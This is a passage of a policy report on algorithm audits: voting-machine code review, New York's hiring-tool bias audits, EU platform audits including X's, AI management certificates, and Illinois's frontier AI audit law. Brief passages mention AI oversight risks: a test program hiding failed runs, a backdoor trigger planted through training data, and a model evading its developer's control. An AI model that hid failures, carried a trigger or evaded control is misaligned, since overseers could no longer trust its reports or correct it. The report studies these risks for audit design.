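Manufacturers and election officials objected that the testers had the code and did not face the locks, seals and staff of a real polling place. They were right that the review could not show how likely an attack was. But the official laboratories had also had the code, and they had passed the machines. Under the older federal standards, they reviewed the code mainly for programming style and documentation rather than for ways to attack the system. In 2006 the Election Assistance Commission had declined to accredit one of the main laboratories, Ciber, because it could not show that it had carried out all the required tests. Access to source code helps little if the review criteria cover the wrong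 things or nobody checks the reviewers.

### A hidden function in a DNA program

New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to assess DNA mixtures from crime scenes. FST estimated how much more probable a mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. The medical examiner's laboratory had validated FST on samples whose contributors it knew, and a state commission had approved the program. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the source code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, under a secrecy order. Adams found a function, missing from the published descriptions of the method, that discarded the data from a location on the DNA when the variants found there were together very common in the population. The laboratory had apparently added it after the main validation study, and maintained that it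 made little difference to the results. Adams objected that it could change the strength of the evidence against a defendant without the user noticing. Validation done before the change could not have revealed the function, and a later test would have shown only the final number, not the data the program had ignored. The city replaced FST in 2017, and the judge lifted the secrecy order later that year at the request of the news organization ProPublica.

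### What a laboratory could read at an AI developer

This kind of review would suit much of an AI developer's software, because the programs that train a model, score its tests and filter its answers are ordinary code that experts can read in confidence. Reviewers might find a test program that drops failed runs without reporting them, much as FST dropped data, or a filter that switches off for certain customers. A rule like Nevada's definition of a control program could limit the review to code that affects safety results and safeguards, leaving out the billing system and the design of the app.

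Reviewers can't read a model's weights line by line, as they can source code, to learn how the model behaves. A laboratory can hash the weights like any other file to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company deployed, but the hash doesn't show the model's behavior either. A dishonest engineer could also plant a trigger through the training data, leaving no suspicious code for a reviewer to find.

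Nevada's check that the source code produces the tested program has no practical equivalent for frontier AI models. A laboratory can recompile a slot machine's code in minutes. Retraining a frontier model would cost about as much as the original training, and small differences in the order of the computers' calculations would usually produce different weights. Even an auditor who had read all the training code and data would therefore depend on the developer's records to show that the model came from that code and data.

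Checking that the running model is the approved one is also harder than in a casino, where an inspector can open the machine's cabinet. A commercial AI model usually runs on servers that the developer controls, so the auditor would need access to those servers or a cryptographic proof built on hashes. The system prompt and filters would need hashes too, and they may change every week. Deciding which changes need a new review, as Ontario does, would probably work better than repeating the whole examination each time, provided that the developer does not make that decision.

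## New York City's hiring tools: an audit of results alone

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of software that screens job applicants. An auditor can do the whole audit with just a table showing how many people of each sex and race applied and how many the software selected. In Nevada, by contrast, laboratories read a slot machine's code before any casino may use it. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), Local Law 144 made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

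### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or select candidates for a job or promotion, if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could license the same tool, and only one would need an audit, because the other gives the score no more weight than the interview.

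An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative. It does not have to grant that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. Fines run from \$500 to \$1,500 per violation per day.

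These duties fall on employers, not on the vendors that build most of the tools, because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did.

### Calculating the impact ratio

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for interviews, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so the women's ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. The auditor also calculates the ratio for each racial or ethnic group and each combination of race and sex. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

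US federal hiring guidelines include a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The tool in the example would have to select 240 women to reach that threshold. An employer whose tool falls below it may still be within the law if it can show that the tool measures something the job requires, and a tool with a higher ratio may still discriminate.

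Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city was counting on applicants to avoid employers with bad published results, which would lead those employers to look for fairer tools.

The calculation reveals no trade secrets and works on any kind of tool. With groups this large, a gap between 30% and 21% would also arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the tool treated men and women alike. With only ten applicants in each group, selecting three men and two women would give a similar ratio of 0.67 but provide almost no evidence that the tool treated them differently.

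### What a good ratio can hide

A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample. So would a tool that wrongly rejected 40% of the qualified applicants in every group. The ratio only compares groups, so it cannot reveal errors that affect all of them equally or show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, so a video-interview tool could mark down everyone with a speech impairment and still have ratios of 1.0 for sex and race.

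Using the median can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The employer would publish a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 people, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women, the ratio at the cutoff that affects people's chances is 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43.

Auditors often do not know an applicant's sex or race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 83% lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

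To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing data would allow. In the first example, suppose another 200 applicants had not stated their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 210 / 1,200, or 0.175, and their ratio 0.58. If the tool selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.14. In the real audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

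They also found problems with the data that auditors did have:

- The rules allow artificial "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people.
- An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit based on little or none of its own hiring.
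- Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.
- In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

The last of these is discouraging, because the ratio is about as simple as an audit criterion can be. Some of the companies also drew conclusions that the figures could not support. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

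### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants, including 11 with both. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it may not represent employers of warehouse staff, for example.

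The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is not covered. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many should have. The team wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed its survey said that the law did not apply to them. One reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which may be the law's clearest effect on hiring. Nobody knows whether the human reviewers who replaced the tool are fairer.

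The published results were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, some auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. These employers were probably trying to avoid legal risk. The maximum fines for one continuing violation total \$547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit that relied on the published figures could cost far more. Some employers do publish unfavorable results. Gerchick and colleagues, who counted audits instead of individual ratios, found that 53% of the audits in their later and larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8.

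### The auditors' own complaints

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The vendor usually held it, but the law did not require the vendor to provide it, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

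The auditors could also choose which data to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". When applicants' race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

They also disagreed about what an independent auditor is. Some employers had another department do the audit and considered that independent. Some auditors sold advice to the companies they audited, while others thought that selling such advice disqualified them and refused to call themselves auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) tries to resolve these disagreements by adapting financial auditing, with its written criteria, to the New York law.

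Access to source code would have solved few of these problems. The auditors lacked complete, trustworthy data on applicants and the authority to demand it. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor who depends on the client's goodwill is poorly placed to decide either.

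### The Comptroller audits the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department took its list of companies from researchers who had collected published audits, so its review did not cover employers that had not posted one.

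The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

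In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, since an agency that loses most of its complaints and seldom looks for violations will see little evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review the audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

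New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city's main new legislation on these tools in 2026, orders a report on how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It leaves the audit requirement unchanged. Council members were considering further rules on AI after a hearing on 5 October, according to The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026). The more important change may be at the department, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce the law more aggressively in general, but it is unclear whether that will extend to hiring audits.

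Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but does not require a bias audit. Employers there will have to give notice that they use a tool, and courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider any bias testing the employer has done (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

### Pymetrics opens its code

Before New York passed its law, the start-up Pymetrics had let outsiders examine its hiring software. Pymetrics had job candidates play short computer games and used machine learning to recommend some of them to employers. It claimed to test its models against the four-fifths rule before deployment and to retrain any that failed. Computer scientists at Northeastern University checked this claim with the company's cooperation and access to its source code, and published their results in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

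The code was useful because pymetrics built separate models for its clients. An auditor can learn little about one employer's model from the results of another's, but all the models went through the same training and testing software. Reading that software's code let the auditors check whether the bias test did the calculation the company described, whether a model used sex or race as an input, and whether a biased model could pass through undetected. They broadly confirmed the company's claim. An auditor in New York who works from past hiring data learns about a biased model only after it has sorted real applicants.

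Critics objected to the funding and the scope. Pymetrics paid for the audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the academic paper about it, had eight authors, four of whom worked for the company. The auditors tried to offset this by publishing their materials on a page called *Algorithm Audits*, which lets others examine the work.

The objection about scope is harder to answer. The company's own claim determined what the auditors checked, so they did not establish whether the games predict who will do a job well. Seeing the code gave them better evidence of whether the tool met the four-fifths rule, but the rule leaves the same problems undetected whether an auditor applies it to code or to hiring records.

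Pymetrics also volunteered for its audit, and a vendor that expected a bad result could have refused. *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (Engler, 2021) examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

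## Platform audits and AI management certificates: process checks by assurance firms

Auditors of the largest online platforms in the European Union have a legal right to demand data, unlike New York's auditors of hiring tools, who often lacked data because they had no such right. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Accounting firms have done most of this work, so these audits are the closest anyone has come so far to fully testing the accountants' method on algorithms.

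### The yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the Act, a platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. The platform chooses the auditor. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, may not sell it any in the following 12, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

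Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, the level accountants offer on company accounts. They judge compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires an auditor whose opinion is not positive to recommend specific fixes and a timeframe. An auditor who cannot examine something must explain why. The platform then publishes the audit with a report on which recommendations it will follow and why it rejects any others.

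### Two rounds of opinions

The first reports came out in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists the auditors of eight social media platforms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting. Across all 19 platforms and search engines in that round, EY, KPMG and Deloitte did 17 of the audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

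The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| Result | First round, 2024 (19 reports) | Second round, 2025 (23 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
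| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because almost every platform fails. If a platform had 75 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative result, it would have about a 1% chance of avoiding any negative results (0.94^75). In practice, negative results cluster at certain platforms, but the rule still gives a platform that sends some notices late the same overall opinion as one that ignores half of its obligations.

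Auditors also used the labels inconsistently. In the second round, X received no negative result on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because European Commission investigations had kept it from judging ten obligations. Facebook and Instagram had the same problem, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

The results for individual obligations are more useful. Negative results fell by almost half, which may mean that platforms fixed their faults or that they learned which documents satisfy auditors. But the share of platforms failing one obligation, to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it, rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia, which kept the same auditor, went from being the only platform with no negative results to having the highest share of them. A change that large in one year seems unlikely to be due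 to Wikipedia's actions alone.

### How auditors handled recommendation algorithms

Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to elections or to children's health. Much of that risk comes from recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts or videos each user sees.

According to Holznagel, EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender and found that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. In the same audit report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, saying that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain bias. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that the possibility of malfunction is a reason to test an algorithm. That seems right. EY used its access to the code to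 check a published description, much as the laboratories that certified American voting machines read the machines' code mainly for style.

The auditors had some excuse, because the Act does not define how much risk is too much, and the Commission's detailed rules require auditors to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" after reviewing other evidence. Holznagel replies that years of research, press coverage and whistleblowing about recommenders should give any auditor such doubts. An auditor could test a recommender by, for example, opening accounts with a registered age of 14 and recording what it shows them over several weeks.

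The auditors also mostly avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used the text of the Act as its criteria and relied on "management's definition" of vague terms. For example, the Act requires Facebook to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. EY never said that any of the company's definitions was too lenient. The Act also requires platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that users who chose this option on Facebook and Instagram did not stay opted out of profiling, but EY did not raise the issue.

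The auditors did little direct testing. EY described inspecting one submission to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of complaints. Auditors often test an automated process only once, which can be reasonable if the software treats every case alike. But they need evidence that it does so for different users, devices and kinds of complaint, and they seldom state in the published reports whether anyone checked. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

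In the second round, no platform received a negative result on its recommender obligations, compared with 13% to 25% a year earlier. KPMG notes that many platforms still explain poorly how they weight parameters. These obligations mostly concern disclosure and user choice, so a platform whose recommender promotes harmful videos can meet them if it describes the recommender accurately.

### X, its two auditors and the European Commission

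The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings against it in July 2024. Other companies' auditors could avoid contradicting the Commission by giving no opinion on an obligation it was investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte, advised auditors to do this in many cases, saying that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen.

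This is a weak reason, because someone else may always hold more evidence, and an auditor can disclose the investigation and still give an opinion on the evidence available. Albert suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Whatever the motive, the advice means auditors give no opinion where the regulator has most reason for concern.

FTI Consulting, which didn't follow this advice, produced a critical audit. In its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI concluded that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems and that X's measures to reduce systemic risks were ineffective. FTI also noted that X had limited the evidence by treating some information as commercially or legally privileged, despite the auditor's legal right to all relevant data.

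X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no opinion on the ten obligations under investigation. X could have predicted this, although companies may change auditors for many reasons and some European audit rules require it.

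On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. The Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) describes this as the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act. The table compares the two auditors' results with that decision.

| Obligation | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission decision, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design (25.1) | Negative | No opinion | Breach |
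| Searchable and reliable archive of advertisements (39.1) | Positive with comments | No opinion | Breach |
| Explaining how recommendations work (27.2) | Negative | Positive | Not covered |
| Protecting minors (28.1) | Negative | Positive | Not covered |
| Reducing systemic risks (35.1) | Negative | No opinion | Not covered |

FTI and the Commission agreed that X had broken the rule on deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI said X had no established, repeatable process for finding manipulative features, while the Commission objected to one feature, the blue checkmark. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains that Twitter had given the checkmark to accounts whose owners' identity it had confirmed, whereas X sold it to anonymous subscribers. FTI correctly found that a control was missing, but its summary of the finding doesn't mention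 the checkmark, which that control should have caught.

FTI and the European Commission disagreed about X's archive of advertisements. FTI found that X complied, though the search function might be impractical, and that the archive contained the required information, including each advertisement's content and who paid for it. According to the Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the archive was not searchable or reliable, and it was not available through the automated interface that the Act requires. The Commission also found that the archive lacked the advertisements' content and the payers' names, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. FTI finished its work about six weeks after the Commission's preliminary findings, so it had a warning that this archive needed careful testing.

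X later cited the conclusions of an independent audit in its defence on this point. The European Commission rejected the argument, but the episode shows that a lenient opinion from a weak audit can help a company argue against its regulator, a risk people tend to overlook.

The two auditors also differed on the protection of minors. FTI objected that X relied on the age users gave when they signed up. A year later, BDO was satisfied that X removed users under 13 and restricted the advertising shown to users under 18. BDO's published procedures, which omit some details, list no test of whether the stated ages were true. X may have improved in the meantime, but the reports do not show how much of the difference in findings was due to changes at X and how much to the change of auditor.

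### Certificates for managing AI

The DSA audits test whether a platform obeys a law, while certification audits test whether a company follows a voluntary standard. Most certificates give little information about any particular AI model.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers an organisation's "management system" for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines. The company must define which activities the system covers, set objectives, assess the risks and effects of its AI, train its staff, run internal audits, and correct problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. A company can leave out controls it considers irrelevant but must justify each omission.

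Certification usually has two stages. The certifier first reads the company's documents to see whether its management system is complete enough to audit. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the system. An auditor might ask a chatbot company for its latest impact assessment, the name of the manager who approved it, and proof that someone dealt with the problems found. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check every year and a full audit before renewal.

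Under the standard, a company decides how much risk it will accept and shows that it manages AI accordingly. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or list dangerous abilities that a model must not have. The auditor may look at test results as evidence that testing happened, but does not have to test the model.

ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It supplements the general rules for certification bodies with AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against such rules, which gives this market some of the outside supervision that the PCAOB provides for auditors of listed companies.

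Google's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Such a certificate names the organisation, the activities covered, the certifier and the dates. It records that the management system met the standard, not that Gemini or Claude passed a safety test. A customer who reads "certified AI" on a website may easily mistake one for the other.

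AI companies also show customers SOC 2 reports, which come from accounting. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria, and only licensed accountants can sign the reports. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether its systems process data correctly. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer customers Type 2 reports.

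This suits some of the risks at an AI developer well. A SOC 2 auditor can sample requests for access to the model weights and check that a manager approved each one. But the report would not normally show whether the model gives dangerous advice to an authorized user. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

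### Adding tests to the paperwork

Also in October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own certificate, AIUC-1, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

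AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this service, says auditors first examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then tests the agent in thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. A company cannot pass with documents alone, which is an advance on ISO/IEC 42001.

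The number of scenarios is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If an agent passed 3,000 scenarios chosen at random from all the attacks it will face, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of those attacks would succeed. But attackers look for a weak spot and can use it repeatedly once they find it. Scenarios based on past incidents also tend to miss new methods, although AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

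The arrangement also has conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance. It has a reason to find serious faults, because as insurer it would have to pay for some of the damage, but it also earns income from certificates and so has a reason to keep customers happy. The customer chooses both the auditor and the agent to certify, so a company could submit its most cautious agent and leave out a riskier one.

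Companies have begun to obtain more than one of these credentials. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and AIUC-1 certification, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Each covers something different, so the three together give a buyer more assurance than any one alone, but the buyer still needs to check whether all three apply to the product on sale.

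Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the joint offering but warns that better methods do not make an assessor independent. Leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules. Her criticism is still sound, as the disputes over who counted as independent in New York's hiring audits showed.

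### The allegations against Delve

A process audit depends on genuine records. Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other credentials. In 2026 a group of its former customers, writing anonymously as DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions that auditors then signed without doing proper work. The group based its claims partly on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, it said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

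Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients have said they are moving to competitors. Templates could explain a lot of shared wording, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar controls, but not records of meetings that never took place. The allegation that such records exist comes from anonymous accusers and remains unproven.

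The case is unproven, but it points to a weakness in this market. The companies want a report quickly so that they can close a sale, and their customers often file it without reading it, so neither has much reason to pay for a more demanding auditor. A buyer could protect itself a little by asking the auditor directly whether it issued the report and which tests it did, much as EY should have written to Wirecard's supposed bank.

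### Do these audits only reward paperwork?

Critics call such audits box-ticking. Albert argues that even a tough audit like FTI's can entrench procedural measures at the expense of real accountability. Writing a policy is usually cheaper than redesigning a product, so a company that needs a better audit result will write the policy first. The DSA, for example, requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules on when to do these assessments, but did not say whether any feature already launched had needed one.

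Defenders reply that paperwork assigns responsibilities and leaves records that others can use. The DSA audits partly support this. Outsiders now know Facebook's threshold for suspending users and can argue that it is too lenient. They also know that X told FTI it had assessed the risks of its data practices but could not produce the assessment. FTI also recorded that X's compliance officer reports directly to the chief executive, while the compliance team has struggled to assert its authority. Anyone investigating a later failure at X would know from this record whom to question first.

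Some of these gains came from checking the company's account against other evidence. X said its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tried it and found it worked worldwide. X's staff were wrong about their own product, although the wider availability wasn't a violation. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews managers would miss errors like this.

Audit records are valuable, as the defenders say, but only if somebody with power acts on them. FTI documented serious failings at X, X declined to fix several of them, and the next auditor gave no opinion on the same points. The Commission fined X after its own investigation. The records also need to be specific. Researchers who studied the first round of audits often could not work out what evidence the auditors had relied on.

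Better criteria would stop platforms from setting the standard for their own audits. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expects to become the main benchmark for that obligation from the 2025/2026 audits onward. An auditor who accepts a user's stated age as sufficient would then have to explain why that meets the Commission's standard, not just the platform's.

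## Illinois and the European Union: what the law lets an AI auditor see

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that makes the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, roughly as the DSA does for online platforms. California and New York already had AI safety laws, but those mainly make developers publish how they manage risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from transparency to verification. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Nobody has yet done an audit under the law, so its wording is the only evidence of how well it will work.

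### Who needs an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Very few companies meet both conditions. A start-up with a powerful model and little revenue would not need an audit but would still have to publish basic information about the model.

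Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that crosses the threshold after that has 90 days to comply. Section 10(d) requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which deals mostly with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The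 definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time.

### Independence and payment

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any such conflicts that the people who did the work had.

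These rules are weaker than those for platform audits. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice. Unlike the DSA, it doesn't ban related services outright or limit how long one firm can audit the same company. The developer also chooses its auditor and can replace one that is too critical. Gujarat's old system had stricter formal rules, and its auditors still reported false results.

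The Act requires each large frontier developer to pay a share of the state's costs in administering the law. Legislators could have broken the link between developers and their auditors by using a similar levy to pay auditors and letting the state assign them, but they left developers to choose and pay their own.

### What the auditor can see

The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and keep what it learns confidential, and it can restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials.

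The Act handles trade secrets sensibly. A developer can cite them to control how the auditor reads a document, but not to withhold a document the auditor needs. If an auditor needed to read the program that scores a dangerous-capability test, the developer could let the auditor read it on a locked-down computer in the developer's office. Nevada's laboratories have read slot machine code in confidence for years.

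The auditor and the developer may disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", and the Act does not say who settles such a dispute. It does not mention source code or access to the model's weights, and does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run tests. An auditor could argue that some tests are necessary, for instance to confirm that a reported result is real, but a developer could reply that "materials" means only records. The auditor's best protection may be the duty to describe in its report what information it reviewed, because a long list of refusals would make the developer look bad.

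Limits on note-taking could also weaken the audit. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and accountants' standards require working papers detailed enough for another experienced auditor to understand what was done. An auditor who leaves with no notes cannot meet that requirement unless the notes are stored on a secure machine at the developer's office, where a later reviewer could read them. But the Act requires the developer to keep only the report, not the notes.

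Employees may also be reluctant to speak freely with auditors. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. If an engineer told the auditor that a manager had cut a test short, other whistleblower laws might protect the engineer, but this Act does not clearly do so. This seems an oversight, because auditors often learn from interviews what the records omit. Anthropic's plan to let evaluators work inside the company would give them more chances to hear such things.

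### What the public and the state receive

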